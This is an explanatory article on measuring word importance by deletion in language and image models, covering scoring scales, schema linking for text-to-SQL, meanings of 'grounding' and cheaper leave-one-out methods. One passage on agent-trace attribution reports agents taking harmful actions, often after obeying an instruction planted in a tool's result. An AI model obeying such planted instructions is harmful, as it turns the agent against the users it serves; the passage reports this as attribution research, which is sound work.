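# Measuring Word Importance by Deletion in Pretrained Language Models, and What It Shows About Concept Grounding

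## Language models, word importance and the meanings of grounding

A word is important to a language model's prediction to the extent that the prediction depends on it. A common way to measure this is deletion, which means running the model on a sentence with and without the word and comparing the two outputs. The method comes from computer vision, where researchers covered one patch of an image at a time and measured how a classifier's score changed. Most people who use it on text want to explain a single prediction. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Awakening Latent Grounding from Pretrained Language Models for Semantic Parsing*, instead used the measurements as training data, from which a model learned which words of a question refer to which columns of a database. They call this "latent grounding" in their title, which some readers will take as a stronger claim than others, because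 "grounding" has several meanings.

### Tokens, models and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words usually get one token each. Rarer words are split into pieces that are in the vocabulary, so "lower" may become "low" and "er". Deleting one word can therefore mean deleting two or three tokens.

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to each token that might follow, and the probabilities sum to 1. In the book's illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. During pretraining, the network makes such predictions over a vast amount of text, and the training process adjusts its weights after each error. A network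 that gets good at this learns a lot besides grammar, for example that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. "Knowledge in the weights" refers to facts like this one, which the network can later supply even when they don't appear in its input.

GPT, Claude and Llama all predict the next token. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which much of the work on deletion uses, learned to fill in blanks instead. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, its training picks 15% of the tokens in a text at random, replaces 80% of those with a special mask token and 10% with another random token, leaves the other 10% unchanged, and teaches the network to predict the original token in every case. The random and unchanged tokens are included because ordinary text has no mask tokens, and a network that had learned to predict only at masks would be less useful on it. BERT does not write text. Its users add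 a small classifier on top and train the whole network a little further on their own task, which is called fine-tuning.

Removing a word affects BERT and next-token models differently. BERT uses the words on both sides of each position, so removing one word can change its internal representation of every other word. In a next-token model, the removal affects only the representations that come later. BERT's pretraining also makes constant use of a mask token, which can take the place of a removed word. A typical next-token model isn't trained with this token, so anyone removing a word has to close the gap or fill it in some other way.

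This literature commonly uses three scales for the model's output. The simplest is the probability itself. Another is the log-probability, the logarithm of that probability, which is always zero or below. It is convenient because the probability of a longer text is a product, and logarithms turn products into sums. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then has probability 0.77, the pair has probability 0.34, and the log-probabilities −0.82 and −0.26 add up to −1.08.

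The log-odds score compares the probability of a thing with the probability of its opposite:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The log-odds value is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about −2.2 at 0.1. A classifier that answers yes or no typically computes this value first, then converts it to a probability. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a film review gets a weighted sum of evidence of 0.833, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. Machine-learning papers often call this raw score a logit.

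### The deletion score

A deletion score is the model's score for an output on the full input minus its score for the same output once one part of the input has gone:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x without part i)

Here x is the input and f(x) is the model's score for the output, on a scale the experimenter chooses. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021) give this formula, which they call occlusion analysis, in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review of explanation methods. In their version, part i is an image patch or a single numerical feature, and they remove it by multiplying it by zero. Rᵢ is positive if the part raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

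The leave-one-out procedure computes Rᵢ for each part in turn, which takes seven runs of the model for a six-word question. The resulting list of numbers is an attribution, meaning any assignment of importance scores to the parts of an input.

The choice of scale affects comparisons of word importance between sentences and between outputs. Suppose that removing a word from one sentence lowers a probability from 0.99 to 0.90, and removing a word from another lowers it from 0.50 to 0.41. Both drops are 0.09 in probability. In log-probability the second drop is about twice the first (0.20 against 0.10), while in log-odds the first is more than six times the second (2.40 against 0.36). Within a single sentence, the words rank the same on all three scales, because the starting score is fixed and each scale rises with the probability.

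### A question for a database

Liu and colleagues tested their method on text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language programs use to request data from relational databases. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) define the task formally in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*. Given a question q and a schema S, which lists the database's tables and their columns, the system must find the query Q with the highest probability Pr(Q | q, S). The query is correct if running it returns the requested data. Text-to-SQL is one kind of semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into formal expressions that a machine can execute.

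Take the question "Where is the youngest teacher from?", put to a database whose table of teachers has columns for age and hometown. It comes from Spider, a benchmark of 10,181 questions over 200 databases, and Liu and colleagues report that their best system answered it with this query:

`SELECT hometown FROM teacher ORDER BY age ASC LIMIT 1`

The database sorts the teachers by age, lowest first, and returns the hometown in the first row. Apart from the keyword FROM, which introduces the table's name, the question and the query share only the word "teacher". A program that matched strings would find the right table but neither of the columns. To write the query, a system has to treat "where" as a reference to hometown and "youngest" as a reference to age, and also translate "youngest" into an ascending sort.

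A mistake here can be hard to notice. If the table also had a column for the year of hiring, and the system linked "youngest" to that column, the query would run without an error and return a teacher's hometown, but possibly the wrong one. A word that appears in both the question and the database can also be ambiguous. Dave and colleagues give the example of "name" in a film database, which could refer to an actor's name or a director's.

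Word-to-concept linking is the task of deciding which words refer to which concepts. A concept here is anything named in language that a word can refer to, such as a column, a table, or an entity in a knowledge base. When the concepts belong to a database schema, the task is usually called schema linking. *AutoLink* (2025) defines schema linking slightly differently, as finding the subset of tables and columns that a question needs. It explains that supplying the whole schema of a large industrial database adds much irrelevant material and may exceed the model's input limit. *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) calls an error at this stage catastrophic because a correct query is nearly impossible with the wrong columns.

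Finding the right subset requires less than finding the links, because a system could select age and hometown without recording which word corresponds to which column. That might be enough for writing the query, but not for learning how the model interpreted the question. According to *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (2026), schema linking has moved from explicit rules to implicit mechanisms inside language models. With explicit rules, one could look up why "youngest" was linked to age. A language model has no such rule to consult, but one can delete "youngest" and see whether the model still sorts by age.

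Even high accuracy does not show which words a system relied on when it got a query right. On BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 questions over 95 real databases, the best published result that Dave and colleagues found was 81.67% of queries returning the right data. Early results were much lower on Spider 2.0, whose tasks often involve more than a thousand columns. In that benchmark's original study, an agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview, a model long since superseded, solved 17.0% of the tasks, compared with 91.2% on the first Spider. The number of columns is only part of the reason, because the newer tasks are also harder in other ways.

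### Three meanings of "grounding"

In the broadest sense relevant here, grounding connects words to the world. Liu and colleagues start from this sense, quoting the cognitive scientist Deb Roy's definition of grounding as "connecting linguistic symbols to real-world perception or actions". It is usually called symbol grounding, after a problem that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five notions of grounding and complain that people often conflate them. They consider referential grounding central, and define it as whatever makes the word "Paris" be about the city of Paris.

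Liu and colleagues quote Roy and then narrow the term "grounding". Where text is the only medium, they take it to mean mapping tokens to a concept that is itself described in language. In their example, "george washington" can map to a table cell's value or to an entity in a knowledge base. This word-to-concept linking is normal usage in their field. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, observe that language-processing researchers apply the word to any linking of text to data or to something non-textual, whereas cognitive scientists mean the process by which two speakers establish what they need to have in common to understand each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a notion close to the linking sense, which they call epistemic grounding. Their example is MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that looked up patients' symptoms in a store of rules and facts.

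Linking requires much less than reference. The column name "age" is a piece of text, so a system that connects "youngest" with it has connected text with text. Even if the system did this without error, it would remain an open question whether either expression refers to the teachers' actual ages.

The last meaning comes from work on factual accuracy, where an answer is grounded if the supplied text supports it. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, separate this from accuracy about the world, which a model may achieve from its weights or by searching. One of their tests gives the model a document and checks whether a long answer stays within it. Another asks factual questions with no document and no search tool. Performance on the two can differ widely. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% with the document and 30.6% from its weights, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and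 57.1%. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap between one model's scores is weak evidence of a difference in ability by itself, but the models also rank in opposite order on the two tests.

All three meanings apply to the question about the teacher, and the answers can differ:

| Sense of grounding | What it asks about the example |
|---|---|
| Symbol grounding | Is the model's "teacher" about actual teachers? |
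| Word-to-concept linking | Does the model take "youngest" to refer to the column age? |
| Support by the supplied text | Does the hometown in the answer follow from the rows the model received? |

A model might correctly link "youngest" to age and then name a town that appears nowhere in the table. If the teachers were famous, the model could also give the right town from its weights without using the table, and the answer would still be true and consistent with the table.

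In papers that delete words, "grounding" mostly means linking or support by the supplied text. This is to be expected, because an experimenter can remove a word from a question, or a passage from a prompt, and run the model again, but has no similar way to remove a word's connection with the world while leaving the word in place. "Latent grounding" in the title of Liu and colleagues' paper is therefore best read as a claim about links between words and column names or entities, and it needs evidence of those links.

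Getting from a deleted word to such a claim takes several steps. The experimenter removes the word, decides what, if anything, to put in its place, and scores the change in the output. The experimenter then checks whether the score is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the output depends on. Some researchers also train a model with the scores. The last step is to infer something about the original model, for instance that it had already linked "youngest" to age before the extra training.

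## Covering pixels in images and deleting words in text

Researchers worked out most of this procedure on image classifiers, years before anyone tried it on BERT. An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture's pixels and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked whether a network that gives the right class the highest probability has located the object or is just using the surroundings. It might label a picture "car" because there is a road in it, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs would not reveal this.

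### A grey square on a photograph

The test starts with one photograph and the probability the network gives the correct class. The experimenter covers the top left corner with a grey square, runs the network on the altered picture and records the new probability. The experimenter then repeats this, moving the square a fixed number of pixels at a time, row by row, until it has covered every part of the picture. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Zeiler and Fergus used, a square 32 pixels wide that moves 16 pixels at a time has 13 positions in each direction, so covering the whole picture takes 169 runs.

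Subtracting each new probability from the original gives a deletion score for each position. Colouring each position by its score produces a heat map of the picture, strongest where covering lowered the probability most. Zeiler and Fergus coloured the probabilities themselves, which gives the same map in reverse. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues found in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) that the colour of the covering square also affects the map.

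Zeiler and Fergus show three examples from a network trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs. In one, a picture of a pomeranian and a tennis ball, the network's top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible the top label became "tennis ball". They conclude that the network locates objects. The background alone was clearly not enough to produce the label "pomeranian" for this picture, but three examples are too few to establish how often that holds. The size of the drop also needs careful interpretation because the probabilities sum to 1, so the label for another object in the picture can gain the probability that "pomeranian" loses.

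The other two examples compare the output with the network's internal activity. While moving the square, Zeiler and Fergus tracked a feature map, a grid of values showing how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the picture. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In a photograph of a dog among people, the strongest feature map responded to the faces, but the class probability depended on the dog. A network can therefore represent part of its input strongly even when that part has little effect on the output, which is all that a deletion score measures.

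Zeiler and Fergus also used covering to study the internal representation directly. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of each face, and recorded which internal features rose and which fell. If the network represents left eyes consistently, covering the left eye should cause similar changes in all five. In the fifth layer, their measure of disagreement between photographs was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random places. By the seventh layer, the difference between these parts and random places had almost disappeared. The training labels named only the class of each photograph, not eyes or noses, so the fifth-layer result is modest evidence, from five pictures, that the network had formed something like those concepts without labels for them.

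### Removing regions in order of importance

Heat maps computed in different ways are hard to compare by eye, because a map should show what the classifier relied on, which may be the context rather than the object itself. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed a test that uses the classifier instead. If a heat map ranks the regions of a picture correctly, destroying the top-ranked regions first should make the classifier's score fall quickly.

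They call this region perturbation. Suppose the heat map orders L regions from most to least important. The experimenter starts with the picture x⁽⁰⁾, destroys the first region to get x⁽¹⁾, destroys the second as well to get x⁽²⁾, and continues without restoring anything. The measure of quality is the average fall in the score:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩, with k running from 0 to L

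Here f is the classifier's score for the class, the angle brackets stand for the average over all pictures, and AOPC is short for "area over the perturbation curve". If a picture scores 0.90 and removing three regions in turn lowers the score to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20, the falls from the original score are 0 (before any removal), 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70, which average 0.40. If another heat map ranks the same regions in the opposite order and the scores are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, the average fall is 0.30. Both orders end with the same picture, but the first gives a higher average because it removes the more important regions earlier.

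Samek and colleagues compared three methods, none of which covers anything. All three compute backwards through the network from the output to the pixels:

- Sensitivity analysis takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a tiny change to the pixel would change the score.
- Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus had used for their other visualizations, projects activity back through a reversed copy of the layers and discards negative values on the way.
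- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among the neurons of each layer in proportion to their contributions, so that the pixels' shares add up to the score. A negative share marks evidence against the class.

Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 pictures from each of three datasets. In each picture they replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, destroying 15.7% of it, and they repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance. LRP produced the largest average fall on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. Sensitivity analysis came last, and on one dataset it did worse than removing regions in random order. They suggest that the classifier's derivatives were unreliable on that dataset because it had been trained on different pictures.

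All five authors had also co-written the paper that introduced LRP. They rightly point out that the test does not assume LRP's rule about shares adding up, but the comparison involved only two trained networks. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a picture with a grey square to obtain importance scores, whereas Samek and colleagues removed parts to check scores they had obtained another way.

### Image attribution today

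Both experiments used convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels step by step. These have since been largely replaced by vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process each patch as a token. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods, including occlusion, on eight networks of both kinds. The ranking of the methods on one network was a poor guide to their ranking on another. The average correlation between rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The 2015 result in favour of LRP therefore may not hold for current networks.

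Their benchmark also includes a modern version of the question about surroundings, checking whether the highest point of a heat map falls inside a box around the object. Occlusion passed on 66% to 96% of pictures, depending on the network, but the boxes are so large that a random point passes on about 61%. A failure can mean either that the heat map is wrong or that it correctly shows the network using the background.

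Removing regions in order remains a standard test of heat maps. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) sets the 196 patches of an image to zero one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and takes the difference between the areas under the two score curves. A good heat map gives a large difference, because the score drops early when the most important patches are removed first and late when they are removed last. On ImageNet, the difference was 0.38 for the study's new method and 0.27 for an older method based on attention weights.

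The methods that do best on such tests now search over combinations of regions, according to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A simple search tries every region, keeps the one that raises the score most, then tries each remaining region together with those already kept, and so on. Ranking 64 regions this way takes 2,080 runs, against 64 for covering each region once. Gu and colleagues instead sample whole sets of regions and refine the sets that score best, which can find regions that matter only in combination. In two models that answer questions about pictures, a single mask from the search corrected 94% and 96% of wrong answers about what a picture contained.

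### From pictures to documents

Explaining a prediction by withholding one input at a time predates the grey square and did not begin with images. In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published a version that scores each input variable by how much the prediction changes when the variable's value is unknown. Six years later, Martens and Provost objected in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* that a score for every variable is of little use for documents. The datasets in one popular collection had a median of 18.5 variables, but a document classifier typically has one for every word in its vocabulary, so it has at least tens of thousands.

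Martens and Provost looked instead for a minimal set of words whose removal changes the document's class, so that removing only some of them would leave the class unchanged. Their main application was a system that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. For one page that the classifier had marked as adult content, the set had six words, including "enter", "adult" and, more surprisingly, "welcome". They explain that the front pages of such sites often welcome visitors and ask them to confirm that they are adults. The classifiers used only word counts, so removing a word meant setting its count to zero. Most words already have a count of zero in any given document, and a list of counts has no word order or grammar to disturb.

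Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) extended the image research to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. Three of the five authors had worked on region perturbation. They trained a convolutional network to sort newsgroup posts into twenty topics, scored the words of each post with LRP and with sensitivity analysis, and then removed words in order of score. They removed a word by setting its vector, the 300 numbers that represent it in the network's input, to zero. Among posts the network had classified correctly, accuracy fell fastest when they followed LRP's ranking. When they removed the words with the most negative LRP scores from misclassified posts, accuracy rose, as would be expected if those words had counted against the right topic.

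*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), a longer paper by the same group, states the general principle that a word is highly relevant if removing it strongly lowers the classification score, an idea taken from the region-perturbation study. It also gives evidence that sorting posts by topic was an easy case for transferring the method from images to text. A version of the network that processed one word at a time, and so ignored word order, classified 79.8% of test posts correctly. Versions that processed two or three neighbouring words together reached 80.2% and 79.8%, and a linear classifier using word counts reached 80.1%. Since word order made almost no difference to the task, deleting words could do little harm by disrupting that order. The group's next test, in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017), used a network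 that processes a sentence in sequence, and deleting words by LRP's ranking again had the most effect.

Liu and colleagues name this line of work as their inspiration, mentioning research on the importance of individual pixels and citing the longer Arras paper when they explain why they erase words. But their method is closer to covering pixels with a grey square. Arras and colleagues removed words to check LRP scores, whereas Liu and colleagues score a word by how much removing it lowers the model's confidence that the question mentions a particular column or entity.

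### How far the analogy holds

The same arithmetic works for text. An experimenter needs only the model's output with and without a part, regardless of the network's internal structure, and can remove words in order of importance just as Samek and colleagues removed image regions. The differences between the two methods come from the differences between words and pixels.

A single pixel carries almost no information about what a picture shows, so the experimenter has to choose how large a region to cover, and someone then has to look at the picture to identify what the region contained, such as a dog's face. Text is already divided into words, and a single word such as "youngest" can express everything that links a question to a column. Text is therefore the better medium, at least for linking words to concepts, since each score already belongs to a word one might want to link. Names such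 as "george washington" are an exception, because two words share one concept.

A grey patch also leaves every other pixel in place, whereas deleting a word and closing the gap moves all the later words forward. Arras and colleagues avoided this shift by zeroing the word's vector, and Liu and colleagues by putting an unknown-word token in the gap.

Deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical or change its meaning. Without "is", the question "Where is the youngest teacher from?" is ungrammatical. Without "from", it becomes a grammatical question about where the teacher is now, and hometown is no longer the right column. Covering a pomeranian's face in an image does not change the correct label, so a drop in the score means that the network has lost evidence it was using. After a word is deleted, the score may drop because the correct answer has changed, as it should in a competent model,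 or because the sentence is now ungrammatical. The score alone does not distinguish these two cases.

The other large difference between images and text is redundancy. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), which studies networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, describes language as dense in information and images as highly repetitive, so that a missing patch can often be recovered from its neighbours. Training methods reflect this difference. *Multi-Modal Masked Autoencoders for Medical Vision-and-Language Pre-Training* (2022), for example, hides 75% of each image but only 15% of each text. Because of redundancy, covering a small area with a grey square may barely change the score even when the network uses that area, since the surrounding pixels supply the same information. In "The film was not good", no other word carries the negation, so deleting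 "not" reverses the meaning, and a classifier that handles negation should reverse its verdict. Removing one part at a time therefore works better for such words than for pixels. Texts can also repeat themselves, however, and single deletions then underestimate a word's importance in the same way.

A heat map loses some of its visual value when applied to text. In an image, when the grey square moves by less than its own width, neighbouring positions overlap and their scores tend to change gradually, so an isolated spike looks suspicious. In text, there is no reason to expect neighbouring words to have similar scores. In the teacher question, the adjacent words "the" and "youngest" should ideally score very differently.

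Vision transformers have narrowed the technical gap between images and text because they also process images as tokens, but researchers still treat the two kinds of token differently. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests attributions for a model that answers questions about pictures. It blurs the selected regions of the picture, which preserves their rough colours and brightness. It replaces the selected words of the question with a padding token, a filler normally used to make inputs equally long, so only the words' positions in the sentence remain.

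## Scoring a word by the change its removal causes

An experimenter measures the probability that a model assigns to the column age for the question "Where is the youngest teacher from?", then removes "youngest" and measures it again. The deletion score of "youngest" for age is the drop between the two measurements. Both measurements are for age, even if the model assigns a higher probability to another column after the deletion.

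### Probability, log-probability and log-odds

A network that has to choose one column from a list first computes a raw score for each. The softmax function then turns these into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) compute deletion scores from either raw scores or probabilities in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. The two deletion scores can disagree because a column's probability also depends on the raw scores of the other columns. Suppose the only columns are age, with a raw score of 2, and year of hiring, with a raw score of 1, so age has a probability of 0.73. If removing "youngest" raises the year of hiring to 2 and leaves age at 2, the probability of age falls to 0.50. The deletion score for "youngest" is then 0.23 when computed from probabilities and zero when computed from the raw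 score for age.

If p is the probability with the word and p′ the probability without it, the deletion scores on the three common scales are:

- probability: p − p′
- log-probability: ln p − ln p′
- log-odds: ln( p / (1 − p) ) − ln( p′ / (1 − p′) )

The three scales agree on the ranking of a question's words for any one concept, but they can disagree between concepts, which start from different probabilities. Suppose a model estimates separately, for each column, the probability that the question mentions it. Deleting "youngest" lowers the probability of age from 0.99 to 0.90 and that of hometown from 0.60 to 0.50:

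| Scale | Score for age | Score for hometown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Log-odds | 2.40 | 0.41 |

Matching each word to its highest-scoring concept links "youngest" to hometown on the first two scales and to age on the third. The choice of scale therefore matters for any method that scores words against columns and then compares those scores across columns.

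One reasonable argument for log-odds comes from simple classifiers that add up a weight for each word and treat the total as the log-odds. Deleting a word from such a classifier's input changes the log-odds by exactly that word's weight, whatever else the sentence contains. The change in probability depends on the other words. A word with weight 2 scores 0.38 if it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but only 0.006 if other words have already brought it to 0.993. Neural networks don't add up evidence this neatly, though, and log-odds can give high scores to tiny changes in probability near certainty. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 scores 2.30, nearly as much as a fall from 0.99 to 0.90, although it would hardly ever change a decision. Probability seems best for measuring how far a word affects the model's decisions, and log-odds for measuring how much evidence the word supplies.

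### Relative scores and negative scores

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a fourth scale. They start from the loss S = −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The loss is 0 when the model is certain of the right answer and grows as p falls. A word's importance is the relative change in the loss when they erase the word, averaged over the test examples that contain it:

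I = average of (S without the word − S) / S

Their printed formula has the subtraction the other way round, but that version can never give a score above 1. They report scores as high as 104, so they appear to have used the form above.

A score of 1 means the loss doubled. Dividing by S makes the score very sensitive to the model's starting confidence. The fall from 0.99 to 0.90 now scores 9.5, while the fall from 0.60 to 0.50 scores 0.36. A few sentences where the model was nearly certain can therefore dominate a word's average.

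Li and colleagues applied the score to three networks trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 11,855 sentences with labels from very negative to very positive. All three networks process a sentence word by word. The simplest, a plain recurrent network, carries forward a running summary of the sentence. An LSTM adds gates that control what the summary keeps, and a bidirectional LSTM processes the sentence both forwards and backwards. In all three, words that express a judgement scored highest. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the bidirectional LSTM, 32 in the LSTM and 3.3 in the plain network, and "disaster" scored 3.7, 3.4 and 0.02 in the same order.

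They conclude that the LSTMs are more sensitive to sentiment words, presumably because of the gates. This may be right, but the relative scale alone would produce some of the same pattern. The bidirectional LSTM was the most accurate of the three (52.6% of sentences, against 50.1% and 45.3%), and a network that gives correct labels higher probabilities has smaller losses to divide by. Scores in log-probability or log-odds would have been a useful check.

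A negative score means that the model did better without the word. The lowest possible score is −1, which means that removing the word eliminated the loss. In the bidirectional LSTM, "revelatory" scored −0.90 in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Removing the word cut the loss by 90%, as would happen if the probability of the correct label rose from 0.10 to 0.79. "Skip" scored −0.83 in a favourable review that advised readers to skip work to see the film, and "bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". In each case, the network seems to have given the word its usual sentiment without accounting for how the sentence used it. Such scores can help explain why a model makes mistakes.

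What a negative score means depends on which output the experimenter scores. Li and colleagues scored the correct label, so a negative score marks a word that misled the network. If an experimenter scores the predicted label instead, a negative score marks a word that counted against the prediction, and that word may have pointed to the correct label. In word-to-concept linking, a word that lowers the probability of the "age" column may be good evidence for a different column.

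The same study also erased parts of each word's representation. Each word entered the network as a vector of 50 numbers, and the experimenters set one of the 50 to zero for every word. With a widely used set of vectors called GloVe, the 31st number dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, the 26th became dominant. When they removed both, the importance spread over the rest, and accuracy did not drop. Both numbers track how common a word is. A high deletion score therefore shows only that this particular trained network relies on a part of its input, because another network may do the task as well without that part.

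Deleting one word at a time does not directly measure the importance of phrases, so Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's label, much as Martens and Provost had done for web pages. A 120-word review has about 10³⁶ possible sets, too many to try, so they trained a second network by trial and error to choose which words to remove. Its reward was 1/|D| if removing the set D changed the label and zero otherwise. A penalty for switching back and forth between keeping and removing words encouraged it to remove whole phrases. On hotel reviews with separate ratings for rooms, service, value and location, the network tended to remove phrases about the aspect being rated. The published evidence is a handful of reviews, and the search does not guarantee that the sets are the smallest possible.

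### Scores for generated text

A classifier's output is one label, but a language model's response may run to hundreds of tokens. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use a deletion score for this case. The model has a query q and a context C made up of parts such as sentences, and has produced a response y. The score of part sᵢ is

τᵢ = ln p(y | q, C) − ln p(y | q, C without sᵢ)

The log-probability of a response y is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the input and the earlier tokens of y. The response must stay fixed after each removal, because if the model wrote a new one, the log-probabilities before and after the removal would be for different texts.

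Suppose a model receives the rows of the teacher table and answers "From Leeds.", with probabilities of 0.90 for "From", 0.80 for "Leeds" and 0.95 for the full stop. The log-probabilities add up to −0.38. When the experimenter deletes the youngest teacher's row, the probability of "Leeds" falls to 0.10 and the other two stay the same. The sum falls to −2.46, so the row's score is the difference, 2.08. Because the score adds up the changes for each token, the experimenter can see that the whole effect comes from the town's name.

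When the model scores the later part of a response, the earlier part is still in its context. If a longer answer mentions Leeds twice, the second mention may remain probable without the row, because the model can copy the name from the first. A summed score does not distinguish a token that doesn't depend on the row from one that depends on it through an earlier token.

Long responses also tend to produce larger sums. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the sum by the number of tokens, which would turn 2.08 into 0.69. This doesn't change the ranking within one response, and it makes comparisons of typical tokens across responses fairer, but it dilutes an effect that falls on a single important token. If "Leeds" were one token among a hundred and nothing else changed, the row would score only 0.02.

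### Why this word and not that one

Predicting a word involves several decisions. To continue "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", a model has to select a verb form ending in "-ing" and a verb for something dogs do and people want to stop. An ordinary importance score combines the evidence for all of these decisions. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that such scores usually rate the last word before the predicted word as the most important. Here that word is "from", which explains the "-ing" but not why the model predicted "barking" rather than another verb.

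Their solution is to score the choice between a target t and an alternative a, which they call the foil:

Rᵢ = [ q(t | x) − q(t | x without i) ] − [ q(a | x) − q(a | x without i) ]

q is the model's output for a token. The first bracket is the ordinary deletion score for the target, and the second is the same score for the foil. If removing "from" makes "barking" and "crying" each four times less probable, the brackets are equal in log-probability and "from" scores zero, as it should, because it does not help distinguish the two verbs. In Yin and Neubig's illustration, "dog" makes "barking" more likely relative to "crying", and "stop" makes "barking" more likely relative to "walking".

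The contrastive score is also the same whether it is computed from log-probabilities or raw scores. The softmax divides both tokens' exponentials by the same total, so the difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their raw scores. When the only outcomes are yes and no, the contrastive score in log-probability is exactly the log-odds score, so a log-odds score can be read as explaining why the model output yes rather than no.

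Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". In each pair, an earlier word, here "teenagers", determines which version is grammatical. They measured how high that word ranked using the average of 1/rank, which is 1 if the word always comes first. For deletion scores, the contrastive form raised the average from 0.61 to 0.65 in GPT-2 and from 0.64 to 0.71 in GPT-Neo, a similar but larger model. Random scores averaged 0.58 and 0.59, respectively. The improvement was modest, and it was not consistent on sentences where GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word. The test also assumes that the model relies on the word that determines the grammar, which is plausible when the model chooses correctly but doubtful otherwise.

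For databases, a contrastive score is often more useful, because it measures how deleting a word changes the model's preference for one column over another. Deleting "youngest" may lower the probability of every column in the teacher table, because the question has become less clear. Comparing the age column with the hiring-year column cancels that shared loss and leaves the part of the word's effect that favours age.

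### How much to remove at once

The formulas work for a part of any size, and the right size depends on what the experimenter wants to explain. To score a word, the experimenter should remove all its tokens together, because removing only "er" from "lower" leaves a different word. A name such as "george washington" should also be removed whole. For a model that answers questions from documents, removing a whole sentence or paragraph is often more useful, because the user wants to know which passage the answer came from.

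Agents are language models that carry out tasks over many steps by using software tools, so the natural unit to score is a step. Chen and colleagues divide an agent's record into user messages, stored memories, the agent's replies and tool uses, counting a tool call and its result as one step because neither makes much sense alone. They collected 1,351 records and labelled the step that was the main cause of the agent's final action in each. A language model proposed the labels and people reviewed them. They then compared leave-one-out with an incremental method, which reveals the record one step at a time and scores each step by how much revealing it raises the log-probability of the final action.

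Each method did better on one kind of record. When the agent had done what the user asked, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 37% of 409 records and the incremental method in 62%. When the agent had done something harmful in the same environment, often because of an instruction planted in a tool's result, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 60% of 231 records and the incremental method in 35%. A likely explanation is that later steps in an ordinary task repeat much of the user's request, so the action stays probable when the request is removed, whereas less of the remaining text supports an action prompted by a planted instruction. However, the labels are judgements about causes, and mistakes in them may explain some of the methods' apparent failures.

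### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Leave-one-out over n parts requires n + 1 runs of the model. This takes very little compute for a short question. It takes far more for a large model with hundreds of sentences in its context, because there are hundreds of runs and each one processes nearly the whole context again. If every part has the same length, the total compute grows roughly with the square of n.

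Liu, Kandpal and Raffel built AttriBoT, a system that combines several ways of reducing this computation. They tested it on questions that a model answers from supplied text, mainly with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

Caching avoids repeated work. Removing the 40th sentence from a next-token model's input doesn't change the internal values for the first 39, so the program can store them from the full run and reuse them. On average this halves the computation, which in theory makes scoring twice as fast and in practice about 1.6 times as fast. The scores are the same apart from rounding. This method doesn't work for BERT, which uses the words on both sides of each position.

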